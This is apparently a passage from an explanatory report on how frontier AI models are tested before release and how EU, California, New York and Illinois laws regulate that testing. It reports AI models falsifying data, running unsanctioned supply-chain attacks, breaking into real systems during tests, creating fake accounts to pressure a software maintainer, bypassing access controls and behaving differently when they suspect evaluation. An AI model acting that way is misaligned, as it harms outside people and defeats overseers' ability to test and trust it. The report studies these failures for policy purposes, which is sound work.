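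If a model fails each attempt independently with probability *p*, its chance of passing all 10,000 attempts is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. A model with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once. Testers who see no failures can therefore rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives approximately the same limit.

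| Attempts without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3 |

These are upper limits, and the model might never fail. But for a harm as serious as help with a biological attack, even one failure in a million uses could be too many, and 10,000 attempts would have only a 1% chance of finding a failure that rare.

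Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times. Astra falsified data in 17 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of its 100 runs. If Apollo had run the task only 100 times with Astra, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

### Why test prompts are rarely representative

The calculation assumes that the test attempts are a random sample of what users will do, which they almost never are. OpenAI built many of its safety tests from difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the failure rates don't represent ordinary use. This is a sensible way to find problems, since a random sample would consist mostly of harmless requests. But the scores can only be used to tell which of two models is safer, not how often either will fail in ordinary use.

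OpenAI came closer to a representative test by replaying 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents. It kept the earlier part of each conversation and had Astra generate the next turn, while another model simulated the results of Astra's actions. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, such as bypassing access controls without permission, compared with 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags. The test still may not predict Astra's behaviour after release, because OpenAI's customers use the model differently from its staff.

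Criminals keep trying prompts until one works, then may share it with thousands of others. For deliberate misuse, the time it takes an expert to defeat the safeguards is therefore more informative than an average failure rate. The UK government reported that its testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

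The number of runs can also make a firm's testing look more extensive than it was. Anthropic's measurements of Opus 5 came from 12 scenarios that the researchers ran five times each. Those 60 runs cover far fewer situations than 60 different scenarios would.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every test and still be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

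A model may suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic looked for internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2, and found strong ones in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

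Apollo had the same difficulty with Astra. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model wrote that it was being evaluated. Apollo tested it for only three days and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

A model might also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing is real. UK AISI tested whether Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Other AI models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it couldn't reach any real system (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Astra's task was to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and nobody had asked it to attack outsiders, but it did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks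 in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026).

OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI set the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a shortcut on a system they weren't supposed to touch. Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this result didn't prove Astra would respect every boundary, and UK AISI's results show the warning was justified.

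Small changes to the instructions also made a large difference. In early results that UK AISI gave OpenAI, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the later 29.2%, probably because the institute's final report covered a different set of simulations. A company can't infer from either rate how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary work.

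Astra's outputs often raised the possibility that its surroundings were simulated, which they were. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the danger is smaller than the results suggest. But Claude Mythos 5 has attacked real people while repeatedly describing them as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output states that the situation may be simulated.

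Newer Claude models do better in such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree over whether training improved the models' behavior or the models became better at noticing tests. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. Mythos 5.1 was also less likely to state that it was in a simulation. This fits better with Anthropic's explanation that training made the difference, though a model doesn't always write down what it has noticed.

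### Harms that need time or many users

Some harms emerge only after many exchanges, so OpenAI tests conversations about mental health using simulated users who react to what the model tells them. This improves on grading isolated replies, but a simulated user can't form the kind of attachment that Sewell Setzer developed to a chatbot over several months.

Other harms come from many people using the same model. Suppose a chatbot recommends the same small company's shares to ten million people. A tester might find each recommendation reasonable, but together the recommendations could push up the price and leave the last buyers with heavy losses. Testing more conversations one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

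Agents can also influence each other. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task and a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave. Sol used the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra used it in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had also noticed its agents contacting other agents that worked for the same user, but it acknowledges that none of its published measurements cover this.

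### When the test does the damage

Like the Hugging Face attack, other attacks have begun during tests. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment, built by an outside partner, left them connected.

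- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations, and stopped when it realised that they were real.
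- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

A firm can have evidence of a dangerous failure on its own computers for months without knowing. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and didn't find the incident. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

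Anthropic initially described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

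Outside testers have made similar mistakes. In July, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times and found that agents had targeted real people or organisations in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions and Sol took two. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the attempt did no real-world harm.

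UK AISI had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. But, as OpenAI points out, it hadn't told them explicitly what they could and couldn't do there. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in these tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That makes the tests safer but less like real use, and perhaps easier for a model to recognise.

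### Who should do the testing?

A firm's own staff have the best access and the most time, while outsiders have less reason to want a particular result.

| | The firm's own testers | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Potentially everything, including training data and early versions | Whatever the firm allows. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought, but not Sol's |
| **Time** | Can start during training and continue after release | Apollo had three days with Astra. The research group METR has eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and the two can agree to extend this |
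| **Independence** | Their employer profits from the release | They don't work for the firm, but usually need its cooperation |
| **Freedom to publish** | The firm decides | Depends on their agreement. UK AISI published its own report on Astra |

The access outsiders get affects what they can learn. Apollo wanted to know whether Astra was more aware of being tested than its predecessor, Sol, but without Sol's chain of thought it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. METR has much broader access under its agreement with Anthropic. Its investigators can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information.

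Outsiders also bring skills and ideas that a firm may lack. UK AISI based its test of Astra on attacks that other models had recently made on real software projects, and found a problem that OpenAI's own test had missed. But it did not publish the full results until 28 September, more than three weeks after the release. Customers who read only OpenAI's short *Safety overview* (2026) on release day would have read that Astra was "better aligned" than Sol, but nothing about the simulated attacks. OpenAI did include UK AISI's early findings in the much longer system card.

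Publishing red-teaming results in full isn't always desirable. The security firm Irregular also tested Astra, and the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* leaves out the technical details because some of those flaws may still be present. A regulator could review these details privately, but the public can't easily tell whether a firm has a good reason for leaving them out.

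### Is red-teaming just for show?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues reviewed how companies and researchers used red-teaming. They found little agreement about what it was for, who should do it or what should happen to the results. They thought it could be valuable, but argued that presenting it as a solution to every risk came close to "security theater", a display that makes people feel safer without protecting them.

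Firms now publish far more detail than they did then, and some tests have clearly affected releases. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI reportedly scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. The firms delayed or gave up sales, which they would have had little reason to do if they were testing only for appearances.

Testing has also improved models that went on sale. The UK government says developers have used UK AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. After its own incidents, Anthropic added tests for the behaviour it had missed and set security requirements for partners who test unreleased models without safeguards.

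The charge is more convincing when no result would have changed the firm's plans. A firm can answer it by announcing in advance which result would stop a release. OpenAI has published thresholds for some of its biology tests, so outsiders can at least see when a model crosses one. It was vaguer about its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, which was lower for Astra than for Sol. It said it wouldn't accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models were safe, and promised to explain its approach in the coming months.

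## Which laws now make firms test before release, and what do they require?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to test them for severe risks before and after release. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the amount of testing depends largely on what each firm has promised. None of the four requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, although the EU can have one taken off the market.

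### The European Union's rules for the most capable models

Most of the EU's AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring, but one part covers general-purpose models. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also apply these duties to models below that threshold.

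A developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, so officials may hear about the model months before release. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

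These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has since amended the Act, postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Enforcement for general-purpose models still began on time. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. This ban regulates the technology itself, which Wang, Barocas and colleagues had suggested such images might justify.

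### Testing throughout a model's life

The Act describes the testing duties in only a few lines. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a firm that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

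That chapter asks a firm to test a model repeatedly:

1. The firm writes a safety framework with its own risk thresholds and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
2. During development it runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when it has used a certain amount of computing power or is about to give more people access.
3. Before release it carries out a full assessment, normally with independent outside evaluators. It can do without them if it can't find suitable ones, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.
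4. By the release date it sends the AI Office a report on the tests and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. In some cases it can send a short version first and the rest up to 15 working days later.
5. After release it monitors how the model behaves in real use. It updates the report if its reasons no longer hold, and at least every six months for its most capable models.

The firm has to test before release, and the early tests could catch a dangerous ability while staff are still working on the model, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. But officials don't have to check the results before release. The AI Office may receive the main report on the day of release and read it weeks later.

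### The AI Office starts to use its powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face. It can demand documents, get access to a model to run its own tests, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is 3% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to answer a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

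The office prefers to start with informal discussions, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It may use its formal powers if these aren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) explains how developers must provide access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts to help examine it.

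The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI firms to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

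In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both firms had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The office's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how firms monitor the use of their models. One question is whether developers test models in environments the models can't escape.

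The investigation may fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the firms' experiments. The Commission can reply that developers already have duties while they are building a model, including the duty to notify the Commission. It could also argue that an agent that attacks a real company has gone beyond an internal test. If the lawyers are right, the EU's testing rules don't cover dangerous failures that happen during pre-release tests.

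The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number of staff working on AI safety across the office at 40. According to the European Commission, a panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October.

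### Why California chose to "trust but verify"

After California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier AI. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state trusts firms to design their own safety measures, because they understand the technology best, but makes them disclose what they do so that others can check it.

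*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the "evidence dilemma" behind this approach. A legislature that writes detailed rules too early may be stuck with bad ones, but people may get hurt while it waits for better evidence. Disclosure is meant to produce that evidence in the meantime. After two years of receiving incident reports, a state should know more about which tests to require.

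The approach works less well for a danger that could cause a catastrophe the first time it appears, because there would be no evidence of the danger until the harm occurred.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped design this approach as one of the Carnegie report's writers, has joined Anthropic. Another of the report's writers has joined the California agency that receives firms' safety reports. These moves show that firms and regulators recruit from the same small pool of experts, but they don't make the writers' reasoning wrong.

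### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies the "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) gives the full text. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

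A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the firm's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, the security of its model weights and the risks from internal use, among other topics. But the law doesn't specify any test or threshold. A developer could probably comply by stating that it uses outside testers only occasionally.

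By the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played. A system card like the one for GPT-6 Astra can satisfy this duty.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. This definition could cover a biological attack, but it excludes a false claim about a mayor, a sexual image of a former partner, and most of the harms in the lawsuits about chatbots and teenagers.

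The law partly covers internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before partners got access, so a similar model's entire period of internal use could fall between two reports.

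SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to manage these risks. A developer can't punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate it. This protection might have helped the OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring, if managing such risks was part of their job. The law doesn't clearly protect staff who take their concerns to journalists or outside researchers.

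### How a published promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

Suppose a firm's framework promises that outside experts will test each new model for four weeks. A rival is about to release a similar model, so the firm stops the tests after one week and releases its own. The firm has broken its framework, and the attorney general can sue. If it also reports that the experts completed all four weeks, that false statement is a second violation.

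SB 53 makes it unlawful for the firm to break its promise. Without the law, outsiders could have criticised the firm, but a consumer-protection lawsuit would have had to show that the promise misled the public. An employee who knew that the tests had ended early could report it to the attorney general, and would be legally protected if their job was to manage such risks.

SB 53 also settles part of the argument over Google's 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Google called the model experimental, but the law counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, whatever the developer calls it. The law makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have tried to use this exception, but that would have been hard to justify when so many members of the public were already using the model.

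A firm can still weaken its promises, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its general promise to pause, as it did in February 2026. A firm can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a separate, voluntary document. The ban on misleading statements still applies to what a firm tells the public about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it says it.

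### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The final amendments, which became law in March 2026, removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

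The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats much of SB 53 word for word. Unlike SB 53, it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework. New York is also setting up an office, funded by the large developers, within its financial regulator to run the law. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it may respond to a new danger without waiting for the legislature.

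Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using the same basic template. The law takes effect in January 2027 but doesn't require developers to have a framework until January 2028.

The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The developer must hire an auditor with experience in frontier AI safety. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any significant failure to comply. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

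Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law's audit requirement as a move from transparency to verification. The requirement goes well beyond the White House accord, which lets firms keep their audits private. But the Illinois auditor checks whether the firm has met its legal duties, including following its own framework. If that framework commits the firm to little testing, the firm can pass the audit without testing its models thoroughly. The firm also chooses the auditor, who may have an incentive to be lenient in order to be hired again the next year.

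An audit could still reveal problems that a system card leaves out. The auditor must examine the firm's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough power. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, the auditor might look at what happened after employees warned executives, and whether the staff on call had authority to stop a test.

New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state until they file a disclosure statement. The statement mostly contains names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Unlike a licence, it doesn't require officials to judge whether the model is safe. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

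### The four sets of rules compared

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When does it apply?** | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| **Which models?** | Those trained with over 10^25 operations, and others the Commission adds | Those trained with over 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only if the developer's revenue exceeds $500m | Same as California | Same as California |
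| **What must the firm test?** | Systemic risks, before release and throughout the model's life | Whatever its framework promises | Whatever its framework promises | Whatever its framework promises |
| **What must it report about its tests?** | A full report to the AI Office, normally by release | A public summary by release | A public summary by release | A public summary by release, and an annual audit report |
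| **Who sees more than the public?** | The AI Office | The state, for summaries about internal use | The state, for summaries about internal use | The state, for summaries about internal use, and the auditor |
| **Can officials stop a release?** | They don't approve models in advance, but can have one restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Not under this law | Not under this law, but the firm must register | Not under this law, but the firm must register |
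| **How soon must it report an incident?** | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **What is the maximum fine?** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties.

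The table doesn't show a gap for smaller developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the 10^26 threshold would have to report critical incidents and couldn't mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't need a framework. The main penalties in all three state laws apply only to large developers, so officials would need another law to fine the start-up for hiding an incident. The EU's rules have no minimum revenue.

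### Would a firm have to report the next Hugging Face attack?

A short deadline helps only if the law counts the event as an incident. The three states use the same four categories of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
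- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the first three categories, because it killed and injured nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth might apply, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls during a test of hacking, not of deception. But OpenAI could argue that the agents broke through a barrier without deceiving anyone. One of the most serious AI incidents of the year may therefore not have been reportable under California's law.

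The EU's Code is broader. Under it, firms should report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks by a model, within five days. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for some other serious harms. These deadlines may not apply either if the Act's research exemption covers the test.

Near misses are valuable evidence because they can show what might go wrong before anyone dies. An approach meant to build evidence for future laws is much weaker if firms can keep most near misses to themselves. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

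The public will learn even less than that. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the figures will be anonymous and combined. Researchers won't be able to use them to compare firms that signed safety promises with firms that didn't, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies.

### Are the rules too weak?

The state laws let each firm decide how much danger is too much. One developer could set its threshold at a model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon, and another at a model that helps an expert invent a new one. Both could comply, although the second might release a model that the first would hold back. Developers also set their own thresholds under the EU's Code, but the AI Office can challenge those thresholds and run its own tests on the model.

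The laws can also encourage firms to make vague promises. The firm that promised four weeks of outside testing risked a lawsuit for stopping after one. If it had promised "appropriate" testing, it could have released the model after a week without obviously breaking the law. A careful firm that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless firm that makes vague ones. New York's requirement for detail should reduce this problem, particularly if the state's new office explains how much detail it expects.

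In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) question whether New York's final law goes far enough. They point out that a developer can report an incident and still argue that someone else was responsible. This may encourage firms to report honestly, since a report isn't an admission of fault, but it also weakens the report as evidence against them.

The state fines are tiny compared with the largest firms' revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes. If its revenue continued at that rate for a year, the EU's maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion.

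A $1 million fine can be enough to make a large developer publish a risk summary on time, because publishing one costs very little. It is a much weaker reason to delay a model when the delay would cost $150 million in sales. A firm that broke its framework would also face bad publicity, and victims might use the breach as evidence of negligence. These consequences could matter more than the fine, but only if somebody discovers the breach.

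### Are they too burdensome?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reason to prefer the states' approach over a fixed list of tests. The examples in the previous section support this, since testers keep having to replace tests that models have memorised or learned to recognise.

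Critics of state regulation worry more about differences between the laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an "emerging patchwork". A developer might have to report one incident to agencies in three states, within 15 days in one and 72 hours in the other two. It would renew its registration every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. But it could use much the same framework everywhere, because the laws share most of their wording. The extra paperwork is a small expense for a firm with revenue above $500 million.

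The EU's rules could be harder on smaller firms. A European start-up might exceed the lower computing threshold long before it earned $500 million, and then have to pay for evaluations throughout the model's life. How much this harmed the start-up would depend largely on what the tests cost.

The US federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill would have banned their enforcement for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an order that sought to weaken such laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. A presidential order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

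New York finalised its law and Illinois passed a new one after the order. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to Capitol News Illinois. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026.

All three state laws allow officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of the state's own, but Illinois allows this only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

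## Should a model need outside approval before release?

The case for requiring outside approval is strongest for the few models that could cause irreversible harm too large for any firm to compensate. It weakens quickly as the requirement covers more models, because each review delays a model that is probably safe.

Suppose one model in 100 would cause a disaster costing $50 billion, and reviewers would catch it 80% of the time. Each review would prevent an average of $400 million of harm, so it would be worthwhile if it cost society less than that, including the cost of delay. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the average would drop to $40 million. Nobody knows the real probability that an AI model is dangerous, which is one reason people disagree so much about requiring approval.

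### From industry tests to a licence

The mildest proposal would leave most decisions with the industry. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a US-led standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release. FINRA can fine or expel brokers. An AI standards body without similar powers could find a danger but be unable to make the firm fix it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards and a duty to correct failures.

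Private certification would reward firms for accepting oversight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball proposes that a government commission should license several private regulators. Each developer could choose one, or none. The chosen regulator would publish safety standards and audit the developer every year, and certification would protect the developer from lawsuits over users' misuse. A developer would lose that protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also wouldn't cover a firm's own experiments, so OpenAI could still have faced lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack.

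Developers might pick the most lenient regulator. Ball would discourage this by letting the government revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. A careful firm would then have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But if one regulator had certified three of the five leading developers, officials might hesitate to revoke its licence over one firm's misconduct, because doing so would expose all three to lawsuits.

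Mandatory government access goes further because firms can't opt out. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* puts the minimum fine at $100,000 for each day the model remains available. The NSA couldn't block the model or make the firm fix it, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. But if the NSA learned, for example, that a model could break into hospital software, it could warn the software's maker before criminals got the model.

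A later bill from Warner would give the government access to models 45 days before release. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Federal review is voluntary for now. Under Executive Order 14409, firms may offer a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

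Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including outside testing and evaluators working inside the firms. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and the government could block an internal training run as well as a release. Parekh calls the combination close to "a license to train". Unlike a rule about release, this system could have covered the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face.

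Amodei would also slow the use of AI to build better AI by having firms wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). OpenAI's proposal from earlier in 2026 is weaker because its evaluator couldn't block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

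Licensing would put the burden of proof on the firm. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2024) propose making a high-risk AI system unlawful until its developer shows that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, and suggest that some duties could apply once a system affects more than a million people.

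Malgieri and Pasquale argue that a late ban can itself do harm. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator restricted the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT, which distressed many people who relied on them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the regulator was right to act, but that a check before launch would have avoided the choice between leaving a harmful product in use and taking it away from people who depended on it. Their conditions for approval suit a hiring tool better than a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer could never show that it was accurate in every possible use.

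| Proposal | Who checks the model? | What happens if the evidence is unclear? |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry standards body** | A body that the industry supports | The firm decides, unless it has agreed to obey the body |
| **Private certification** | A private regulator that the firm chooses | The firm can release the model without a certificate and accept the liability |
| **Government access** | A government agency | The firm can release the model |
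| **Power to block** | An agency or testers it licenses | The firm can release the model unless the agency can justify blocking it |
| **Licence** | A licensing agency | The firm must wait |

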